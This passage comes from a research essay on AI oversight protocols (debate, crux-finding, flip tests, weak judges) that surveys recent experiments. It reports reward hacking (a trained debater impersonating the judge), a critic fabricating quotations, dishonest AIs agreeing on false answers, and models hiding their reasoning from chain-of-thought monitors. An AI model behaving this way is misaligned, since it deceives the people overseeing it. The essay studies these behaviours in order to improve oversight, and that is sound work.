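In the last row, a single bad paper overturns the result. Random checks then have no advantage over reading all 50, and if the agreed limit on *ρ* is 4, Alice loses as soon as she makes the claim. Li and colleagues defend this rule by saying that people should distrust any argument that needs every one of many fuzzy judgements to be right.

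### What the guarantee covers

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because it works on each individual question, not just on average, and because it makes honesty a dominant strategy, so each debater does best to follow the protocol honestly whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every sub-claim and keep *ρ* within the limit at every step. An honest Bob doesn't have to adapt to her strategy.

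The incentive can still be weak in practice. In the example with *ρ* = 4 and three levels, an Alice who lies might win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest one wins all of them. Training would have to detect that difference. The protocol also treats the last human judgement as correct, but a weak judge will sometimes get it wrong.

Bob's task requires no knowledge of the subject, only arithmetic and a source of random numbers. A trusted program could apparently do it, so a second AI may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove that a single AI can convince a judge if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The judge spot-checks the answers, and the number of checks depends on the size of that fraction. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer.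 But they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method covers every computation. When a result depends on every answer being right, the judge would have to check them all.

Li and colleagues prove a matching limit for their setting. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims but can learn whether the bottom ones are true only by asking for human judgements. Suppose the tree has *d* levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*. If the checker asks for *m* judgements, some set of false answers would change the main result and have at most an *m*/*ρ*^*d* chance of being noticed. A checker with an error rate of at most *ε* therefore needs at least (1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*^*d* judgements. For *ρ* = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, this is 58, so the 191 debates above are at most about three times the minimum.

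The limit assumes that human judgement is a black box that reveals only its answers to questions. It counts Bob's predictions of human judgements as questions too, so it applies to the total work done by Bob and the human, not to the human's work alone. The limit doesn't apply if Bob already knows where the flaw is, or knows something about where flaws tend to occur, such as that bugs are common in error-handling code. Partial knowledge helps a great deal. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, one of them false, and Bob picks at random, he reaches the flaw after three levels in one debate in a thousand. If he picks correctly 80% of the time at each level, he reaches it in about half of debates.

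### Why accepting an argument is a sensitive claim

Li and colleagues do not discuss argumentation frameworks, but their measure applies directly to such frameworks. The derivation below is based on the definitions and is not a published result. It assumes that the graph has no loops, as in the four-attack version of the patch dispute, and that the judge can settle the arguments at the bottom by checking facts.

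Suppose Alice claims that an argument with *q* attackers is in. For each attacker, she makes the sub-claim that it is out. The aggregator is AND, so the conclusion is false if any sub-claim is false. Each sub-claim is therefore a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of at least 1, so the total weight is at least *q*. Giving every sub-claim a weight of exactly 1 satisfies the conditions, so *ρ* = *q*.

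Now suppose Alice claims that an argument is out. This is true if at least one attacker is in, so the aggregator is OR. If she names one attacker as in, only an error about that attacker could overturn her conclusion, and *ρ* = 1. If she names three, she would have to be wrong about all of them, so Bob can give each a weight of 1/3 and *ρ* is still 1. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, every attacker she named is out, so Bob is certain to find an error by picking one at random.

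In the patch dispute, the claim that the patch is safe (a) has two attackers, the data-loss objection (b) and the objection about the public function (e). To show that (a) is in, the supporter must show that both are out, so *ρ* = 2. To show that (b) is out, the supporter only has to name the argument about the lock (c), so *ρ* = 1. If Bob knew nothing about the code, he would still catch a false approval at least half the time by tossing a coin to choose between the two objections.

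A judge who checks one of twenty objections to the patch at random would catch the flaw one time in twenty. A 95% chance of catching it would take 59 random picks, with repeats allowed, whereas checking all twenty objections in order would settle the matter for certain. By the lower bound, any method with a 5% error rate needs at least 18 checks. Sampling therefore saves almost nothing under Dung's rule for accepting an argument.

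Longer chains alternate between the two kinds of claim, with AND for each argument the supporter defends and OR for each objection to it. With ten attackers on every argument and four levels, the full tree has 10,000 paths. Because the supporter names only one reply to each objection, the sensitivities multiply to 10 × 1 × 10 × 1 = 100, so a hundred checks would cover everything the supporter's case relies on.

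Regrouping the objections doesn't help either. The supporter could sort twenty objections into four groups of five, claim that every group fails, and then defend whichever group Bob picks. This lowers the sensitivity of each step, to 4 and then 5, but Bob's chance of finding the flaw is still 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20.

The agreed limit also causes a practical problem in an argument graph, because the critic supplies the attackers, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol Alice chooses how to split her own claim. If the limit on *ρ* were 4, a critic could defeat any claim by raising a fifth objection, however silly. A developer combining the two methods would have to drop the limit where the critic supplies the attackers, or count only objections that the critic has defended on request.

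So in a dispute over acceptance, the critic has to do more than pick objections at random. A critic who knows which objection is sound can lead the judge to it in a single debate. If the critic has only a general sense that the patch is unsafe, the obfuscated arguments problem returns, and the judge has to check everything or leave the patch undecided.

### What graded support would change

A more tolerant rule would make acceptance less sensitive. Suppose a claim stands if at most *m* of its *q* attackers stand. If Alice says that all *q* are out, her conclusion can be false only if at least *m* + 1 of those answers are false. Bob can give each attacker a weight of 1/(*m* + 1), so *ρ* = *q*/(*m* + 1). With twenty attackers and *m* = 4, *ρ* falls from 20 to 4.

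The quantitative frameworks, which replace labels with strengths, have this tolerance built in. Under the DF-QuAD rule without supporting arguments, each objection that stands multiplies the claim's strength by one minus the objection's strength. For example, a claim might have a base strength of 0.8, an acceptance threshold of 0.5, and twenty weak objections, each with a strength of 0.1 if it stands and 0 if it has been answered. Four standing objections leave the claim at 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 0.52, which is still above the threshold, but a fifth lowers it to 0.47, so again *ρ* = 4.

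Suppose one of the twenty is the data-loss objection, with a strength of 0.6. By itself it would reduce the claim to 0.32, so it is a sensitive block of one and needs a weight of 1. The other nineteen need a weight of only 1/5 each, so *ρ* = 1 + 19/5 = 4.8. Bob then picks the data-loss objection with a probability of 1/4.8, or 21%, and each of the others with a probability of about 4%. His weights give a rough ranking of cruxes, because he is more likely to check claims that could change the verdict alone or in combination with only a few others. Unlike the diagnostic scores for arguments, the weights depend on the main question. They don't account for how long each check takes or how likely each objection is to be right.

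However, a rule that tolerates four standing objections accepts a patch with four known problems. That may be reasonable if the objections are about style, but not if they describe ways to lose data. The result also depends on who sets the strengths. If the supporter gets a scoring model to assign data loss a strength of 0.1, the most serious objection becomes one of twenty that hardly matter.

Another way to lower sensitivity is to leave the top rule strict and add evidence below it. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a code review with prover-estimator debate, Alice supplies many tests so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. For example, nine tests might bear on the data-loss objection, which counts as answered if most of them pass. If Alice says all nine pass, five of those results must be wrong to overturn her, so *ρ* for that step is only 9/5. This protects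 the answer to each objection from a single bad test. But the supporter still has to answer all twenty objections, so the top step keeps its sensitivity of 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require debaters to give machine-checkable proofs in Lean for mathematical sub-claims, where one error is fatal, and to debate only the fuzzier claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. In the patch dispute, a program could perhaps prove that the code never releases the lock early, while the AIs debated whether the documentation reliably shows which functions other people use.

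## Testing whether a named crux is the real one

Asking the AIs what their dispute depends on takes much less work than searching a graph or running a recursive debate, but their answers may be wrong. An AI that is trying to win has a reason to mislead. Even an AI with no such reason may name the wrong crux, because naming it means predicting how its own reasoning would go under different assumptions, and recent experiments suggest that language models are bad at this.

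### Asking for the crux

Reber and colleagues tested this question on forecasts, looking for cruxes in the disagreements between a model's repeated runs. In a forecast about an airline, how much a rival's bankruptcy matters is a crux if the runs differ over it, but a cash shortage that every run assumes is not, however much it matters to the airline.

They compared three ways of finding cruxes:

1. **In advance.** A model predicts which questions the forecasts will disagree on, without seeing any of them.
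2. **From one forecast.** A model reads a single finished forecast and lists the cruxes in it.
3. **From many forecasts.** A model compares every pair of forecasts and lists the factual questions on which the two take different sides.

The third method was the standard for judging the other two. The forecasts covered 59 games in March Madness, an American college basketball tournament, and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each game had nine forecasts, all based on the same small set of scouting reports, while each event had about 30, each based on its own web searches.

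The same crux can appear in many different wordings. Reber and colleagues therefore used a reranker, a model that scores how well two texts match, to group cruxes when settling one would also settle the other. They took up to 25 cruxes from each of the two lists they were comparing and measured the overlap, which is the share of groups containing cruxes from both lists. (A single forecast yielded only about 12 cruxes per game and six per event.)

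The overlap means little by itself, because a crux that matches no other forms a group of one, and such a group can never be shared. They corrected for this with a permutation baseline, which keeps the groups as they are and shuffles the labels that show which list each crux came from. When both lists contain 25 cruxes, a group of *c* cruxes ends up with both labels with probability

1 − 2 × C(25, *c*)/C(50, *c*),

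where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. This is zero for a group of one, 51% for a group of two and 77% for a group of three. If the two lists were random draws from the same pool, the real overlap should be close to the average of these probabilities.

| Cruxes compared with those from many forecasts | Overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
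| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

Cruxes named in advance fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. This means that the named cruxes were largely about different things from the points on which the forecasts diverged, not that the model would have done better by guessing at random. Before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one crux the model named was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts diverged over facts such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

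The predicted cruxes were also vaguer, which explains part of the gap. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific ones, the gap in the basketball games narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%.

Reading one forecast worked better but still missed many cruxes. In basketball, only 28.6% of the cruxes from many forecasts had a match among those from a single forecast, against a baseline of 37.8%. Two forecasts of a game typically produced four distinct cruxes and nine produced 28, and the number showed no sign of levelling off. For the Metaculus events, it levelled off at around five.

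The size of these gaps is uncertain. Most of the models were small, and a second draw of predicted cruxes moved the Metaculus gap by about ten points. A single reranker decided every match, and the team chose the reranker's instructions by how well its matches agreed with another language model's judgments, not people's. On Metaculus, the model that named cruxes in advance never saw the web pages used for the forecasts. The most important limit for a judge is that the team counted every crux equally. If the cruxes the model failed to predict would barely have moved the forecast, missing them would do little harm.

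### Cruxes that move a market

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measured importance directly. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave eight models recent news about each. For every question, a model had to propose one crux, here meaning a yes-or-no question that events would settle within a particular 30-day window. Another model later determined when and how the crux was settled. Dai and colleagues then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment, *p*, with its average in the 24 hours after, *p*′. The score in bits is

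*p*′ × log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) × log₂[(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)].

If prices behave like well-informed probabilities, the average of this score estimates the mutual information between the crux and the main question. Robinson and colleagues used the same kind of measure for their diagnostic scores.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, about the score of a single move from 50% to 57%. A moment picked at random from the window averaged 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%. The largest movement in each window, which could only be identified afterward, averaged 0.129 bits. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. Scores correlated strongly with general capability (0.90), so the stronger models released since then would probably do better.

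Small differences in wording greatly affected how cruxes scored. One market question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved when the police made arrests, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges came four days later, when traders had already adjusted, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits. Two AIs and a judge should therefore agree on exactly what would settle a crux before anyone checks it.

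Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes improved forecasts. Three other models forecast the main questions, first from the news alone and then with one crux and its eventual answer. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the forecasters' Brier score, a measure of squared error in which lower is better, fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Generally, models whose cruxes moved the market more also improved the forecasts more. GPT-5.4 was an exception, because its cruxes had the third-highest market score but improved the forecasts only modestly. Many of them were about public announcements, which can move prices without being strong evidence of what will happen.

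A market can also move because of unrelated news on the same day, so the scores make sense only as averages over many questions and can't show whether a particular crux was decisive. There is also no market on whether a patch is safe, so a judge needs some other way to see what difference a crux makes.

### Checking conflicts between sampled answers

Neither of these projects had anyone verify a crux in order to correct an answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, did so with DDRG, a system that compares several answers from one model:

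1. The model answers a question three times, writing out its reasoning, and the most common answer becomes the default.
2. The model turns each answer into a graph of quoted claims, with links showing which claims support which.
3. It matches claims about the same thing and lists the conflicts.
4. A second model checks at most three of the conflicts, without being shown the final answers.
5. If it refutes a claim that the default answer relies on, and its evidence favours one of the other answers, the first model tries once more. Otherwise the default stands.

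In one test question, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, another 60 leave, and then all the bees still outside come back. The model gave three different answers for how many came back at the end (90, 15 and 75), and the tie-breaking rule chose 90. The conflict was over whether to subtract the 15 bees that had already returned. The second model found that they should be subtracted, which changed the answer to the correct one, 75.

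Across five sets of questions in medicine, mathematics and logic, average accuracy rose slightly compared with voting alone, from 72.09% to 72.74% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.17% to 66.58% for Llama3.1-8B. For Qwen, the procedure corrected 63 wrong answers but changed 29 right answers to wrong ones. For Llama, it corrected 38 and made seven wrong.

Most of the conflicts did not matter. With Qwen, the second model chose one claim over another 1,241 times, but only 173 questions met the conditions for another attempt. Comparing answers also rarely helped when all of them were wrong. Qwen's procedure fixed 60 of the 442 errors where one of the three answers had been correct, but only three of the 864 where none had.

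It isn't clear that the graphs contributed anything. On a subset of 160 questions, the full system got 118 right, a version without graphs got 117 and simple voting got 116. The model that did the checking was also larger than the one whose answers it checked, whereas a weak judge has to check models stronger than itself.

### Varying the answers and varying the labels

These cruxes differ from the critical sets that a program finds by varying the labels on a fixed set of arguments in a graph. Reber and colleagues keep the question the same and let the model reason again, possibly with different arguments each time.

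The two methods can give different results for the patch. If the supporter says in all thirty runs that the code holds the lock throughout (c), comparing those runs will not identify c as a crux. But c belongs to a critical set because the critic denies it. Comparing the supporter's runs with the critic's would reveal the conflict, though Reber and colleagues compared only forecasts by the same model.

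Repeated runs can bring up a premise that neither AI disputed in the recorded exchange, which no search of the graph could do. For example, both AIs accepted in the opening stage that the project's documentation decides which functions are public. If either AI noticed in a few runs that the documentation was out of date, comparing the runs would show that this premise was open to dispute.

Disagreement between runs is still weak evidence that a claim is decisive. In 30 of the 59 basketball games, all nine forecasts picked the same winner even though they disagreed on many cruxes. It seems sensible to use repeated runs to collect candidate cruxes, then test each one's effect on the verdict.

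### The flip test

The simplest test is to assume each answer to the crux in turn and see whether the verdict changes. On a graph, a program can treat each assumed answer as the judge's finding and recompute the labels. The question about the lock passes this test once the critic has conceded the point about the public function, because either answer then settles the verdict.

Flipping one claim at a time can miss a crux when several objections hold at once. Suppose the working assumptions in the full dispute are that the code releases the lock and that the removed function was public. Reversing either assumption leaves the patch unsafe because of the other, so neither claim passes the test. The program therefore has to repeat the flip under different assumptions about the other open claims, which amounts to Odekerken and colleagues' test for relevance.

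Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, built a version of this test into a system where several model "experts" argue and a program gives every argument a numerical strength. The program cuts the link from one argument to the argument it supports or attacks, recomputes the strength of the main claim, and subtracts the new value from the old. In the earlier DF-QuAD example, two objections of strength 0.6 and 0.5 and a supporting argument from passing tests left the claim that the patch is safe at 0.5. Cutting each link in turn gives these results:

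| Link removed | New strength of the claim | Old strength minus new |
|---|---|---|
| Data-loss objection | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Public-function objection | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Passing tests | 0.10 | +0.40 |

By this measure, the passing tests are by far the most influential argument, even if none of them covers the retry path. The calculation is correct for the graph as built, but the graph gives the tests too much weight. Jin and colleagues likewise write that such results explain how their system reached a decision but don't show whether the decision fits the outside world.

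The flip test can also be run on the AIs themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to explain odd behaviour in language models. The model Gemma-3-27B repeatedly gave the range of a short random-number function as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. An investigating model tested whether the parameter names, "max" and "min", were the cause by changing them to "a" and "b". The error rate fell from 26 in 30 answers to one in 30. The paper counted a change as having an effect if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less. These thresholds are reasonable for 30 answers. If an AI approves the patch about half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 verdicts has a standard error of about 13 points, so a 15-point change could easily be chance.

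For a dispute between two AIs, the whole test might go like this:

1. The AIs and the judge agree on the crux as a yes-or-no question, including which version of the code it concerns and what would settle it.
2. A program assumes each answer in the graph and recomputes the label of the main claim, under every setting of the other open claims that it can afford to try.
3. In fresh conversations, someone tells each AI that the answer is yes and collects 30 verdicts, then tells it that the answer is no and collects 30 more.
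4. They repeat step 3 with a claim that shouldn't matter, such as how the patch names its variables, to see how much the verdicts vary anyway.

Nobody appears to have tried this combination. The fresh conversations matter because an AI that can see its earlier verdict may stick to it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) took this precaution when asking seven models what change to the input would reverse their answer. In one task, the models judged from a few facts whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million.

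With no further instructions, the models nearly always named a change that reversed their answer, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 picked the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the models tended to name one that was too small. In a similar task about people's incomes, this request reduced the share of changes that worked from 97% to 36%.

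An AI asked for a crux could fail in the same two ways. It could name a claim like "The patch corrupts data in production", which would certainly flip the verdict but is about as hard to check as the main question. It could also name something easy to check that wouldn't change the verdict, such as "The retry path lacks a comment". A crux therefore has to pass the flip test and be easier to check than the main question.

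The AI's own suggestions are still worth collecting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their answers helped people predict what the models would do in altered cases. But an AI may have no special insight into its own cruxes. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of such alterations, and each predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. Reber and colleagues found that a model was at most marginally better at naming the cruxes of its own forecasts than at naming those of another model's forecasts. A judge who trusts neither AI could ask a third for candidate cruxes and would probably lose little.

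### Stated and actual reasons

Running the flip test on an AI may show that the crux it argued about has little to do with its verdict. Suppose the supporter approves the patch in 28 of 30 runs when told the code holds the lock, and in 27 of 30 when told the code releases it. Something other than the lock must be determining its verdict.

The most obvious evidence of an AI's real reason is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this is becoming less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

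One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for the best earlier model. An AI with this ability could work through a good part of the patch dispute without leaving a record of its reasoning. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

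OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing out the steps to better base models, and predicts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models improve. Tools that read a model's internal activity don't yet solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues tried three, and none made it easier to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

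A decisive claim can be worth checking even if it isn't the AI's real reason. If the code releases the lock and releasing it can lose data, the patch is unsafe and the judge would be right to reject it, even if the critic objected because its training rewarded finding fault. But the verdict has to follow from the crux independently of the AIs, so the judge may need to check that step as well.

Hidden reasons are more of a problem when the judge is about to approve something. If the code holds the lock, the critic's stated objection fails, but the critic may have rejected the patch because of a defect it never mentioned. The flip test gives some warning of this. If the critic still rejects the patch in most runs when told that the code holds the lock, the judge should press it for another objection before merging.

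## Putting the crux to a weak judge

A judge may still misread the evidence on a claim that passes the flip test, or believe whichever AI sounds surer. Most experiments with weak judges ask for a verdict on the main question and leave the judge to find the decisive point. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, came closest to testing the alternative by having two AIs look for the crux of their disagreement before a weaker model gave the final answer.

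### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang and colleagues call the two AIs consultants and the protocol Disagreement Resolution. It has five steps:

1. Two consultants separately answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning in four or five steps. The protocol continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each consultant reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it states which side has the stronger argument.
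3. Each consultant keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads their final positions and answers the question. It may overrule the consultants even if they agree.

In the debates used for comparison, each consultant had to defend its first answer for five rounds. The test used 620 disagreements that arose naturally on three sets of expert-level questions (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam), with exactly one consultant right in each. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average percentages of correct answers.

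| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge with independent advice from both consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did no better than the 50% a judge would have scored by choosing between the two answers at random, since one of them was always right.

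Jiang and colleagues' results hardly test their claim that the protocol reduces complex disagreements to simpler cruxes that a weak judge can verify. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the consultants reached agreement in 607 of the 619 completed cases, and the judge adopted their answer in 605 of them. Always accepting the agreed answer would have scored almost the same. Only 12 disputes were still open when they reached the judge, whose instructions were to decide which consultant's reasoning was stronger and did not mention picking out one claim to check. The experiment instead shows what happens when AIs may revise their answers, which is also useful to know.

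The bottom row of the table also weakens the case for the protocol, because a developer who knew which model had the better record could have scored slightly higher on average by following that model alone. To rule out one strong consultant as the explanation for the results, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on smaller samples in which each consultant was right about half the time, so that following either one would score about 50%. Across the twelve combinations of consultants, judge and question set, Disagreement Resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. This is better evidence for the protocol than the main result, because it shows that the exchange moved the consultants towards the truth more often than away from it.

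One of their test questions does contain a crux that a weak judge can check. It asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and kept returning to 3 × 7 + 3, which is also 24. The crux is whether that sum uses all four numbers, and anyone can see that it leaves out a 7. GPT-4o-mini got the puzzle wrong on its own, but chose the right answer after Claude pointed out the missing number. This happened in an ordinary debate, where neither side had to concede.

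### Agreement traps

When AIs settle a dispute between themselves, the main danger is that both may end up with the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Their figures imply that this was common. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the final answer was wrong in 229 of the 619 completed cases. At most 14 of these errors could have come from disputes left open or from the judge overruling a correct consensus. So in at least 215 cases (35%), one AI started with the right answer but both finished with a wrong one.

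Traps were worst on the hardest questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 alone was right in 63.6% of its disagreements with GPT-4o, but after the two had conferred, the judges scored only about 38%. Across the experiment, GPT-4o switched its answer in 86% of its recorded moves. Claude changed from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. Stronger models would do better on these questions, but may have the same problem with questions that are hard for them.

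The consultants' confidence did little to help the judge spot wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues coded low, medium and high confidence as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and measured its average squared error. The error was about 0.1 when a consultant ended a turn with the right answer and about 0.5 when it ended with the wrong one. High confidence in a wrong answer gives an error of 0.75² = 0.56, and medium confidence gives 0.25, so the consultants must have given most of their wrong answers with high confidence.

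This coding also limits their theoretical guarantee. They prove that, for a sufficiently weak judge, Disagreement Resolution beats debate if the consultants' confidence is accurate enough. The proof guarantees an accuracy of roughly 1 − 8*β*, where *β* is the larger of the two consultants' average squared errors. But on this scale *β* is at least 0.25² = 0.0625, even for a consultant that is always right, so the guaranteed accuracy never exceeds 50%. The protocol's advantage in the experiment is therefore purely an empirical finding.

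Carro and colleagues found a similar problem among judges. They gave model judges a correct or incorrect general belief about a topic, showed them a debate, and had them discuss it in panels. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority had started with the correct belief. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Agreement between copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and weaker still if they were required to agree.

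Disagreement Resolution also assumes honest consultants. Jiang and colleagues write that a fundamentally dishonest model would make debate and their protocol similarly vulnerable, but their protocol seems more vulnerable. In a debate, an honest AI keeps attacking a false answer to the end. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest AI that never concedes can outlast an honest one that gives way easily, and the judge will almost certainly adopt the result. Two dishonest AIs only have to agree on a false answer to deceive the judge. The team tried prompts that made a consultant eager to please or determined to resist, and accuracy on GPQA stayed between 66.7% and 68.3%. However, these prompts changed the consultant's manner without giving it an incentive to get a wrong answer accepted.

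A judge could make better use of the exchange by looking at why an AI changed its mind. The protocol already has each consultant record which conflicts it thinks it lost. Suppose the critic of the patch drops its data-loss objection because the supporter persuades it that the code keeps the lock on the retry path. The two had disagreed about that claim, the verdict still depends on it, and the judge can check it in ten minutes. The judge should therefore read the code before accepting the agreement. Nobody appears to have tested this rule.

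### Human and model judges

Most of these experiments use a model as the judge, so it matters whether people judge the same way. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, and about half began with a false belief about the wider topic. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

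Debate raised these participants' accuracy by 16 points, to 57.6%, so they still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. Advice from a single AI, which argued for the true statement half the time, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A majority vote among people who had each read the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting the votes by stated confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. For a crux that one person might misjudge, having several people judge it independently therefore looks like a better use of time than having them discuss it.

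Model judges varied much more. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because most of the models already knew many of the facts and had less room to improve. But Gemma's drop does show that reading a debate can make a model abandon a right answer.

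*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker judge then labels the solution right or wrong. The baseline has no critic, only the first model arguing for its own solution. Adding the critic raised the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

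The successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said. In a review of transcripts where the judge reached the correct verdict, the judge had done its own checking in at least 91% of debates in the three successful pairings. The small model gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of cases without a critic but only 31% with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of examining it, so pointing a judge to the right line of code does not guarantee that the judge will read it.

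Rebuttals were unnecessary in the same experiments, since judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. A judge of the patch might therefore need only a short form with the disputed question, the version of the code, one brief argument from each AI, and the verdict that follows from each answer. The form could require the judge to write down which line of code settles the question before giving a verdict. This proposal targets the failure seen in the transcripts.

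### Judges that debaters learn to exploit

The models in these experiments were not trained to persuade the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models are trained to do so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) In their game, one Gemini model played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who argued that her solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

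Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments in which she pretended to be the judge. With Bob in the game, she did not develop these tricks. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and stayed near that peak. Training with the true answers instead of a judge reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

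Bob also needed limits. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting his critiques to 150 words or fewer restored the balance but made subtle errors harder to explain. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and restricting its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the damage. Bob had learned to bluff, which is probably why rebuttals helped here and not in the untrained debates.

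They also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. He learned this slowly, although the same model quickly became good at recognising correct solutions when that was its only task. Knowing where an error is and convincing a weak judge of it are evidently different skills. Part of the difficulty came from the question put to the judge. A flawed solution can still end in the right number, so a judge who finds a mistake may still have to solve the whole problem. Asking only about a crux removes this work, provided someone has already shown that the verdict depends on it.

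### How many checks are enough

A judge who can check only part of a claim needs to know how much a passed check is worth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* answers this for a person who questions one AI about a fixed claim. The answer depends on two numbers that somebody has to justify for each task:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly.
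- *c* is the lowest chance that the judge carries out the check correctly.

In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes a check with a probability of at most

*p* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

The judge keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*p*, and the judge rejects the claim if any check fails. The judge accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the target is 20. Clarifying questions don't change the score.

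The rule works because a false claim's score can't rise on average. At each check, the score is either multiplied by 1/*p*, with probability at most *p*, or drops to zero. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far and the judge decides during the checks when to stop.

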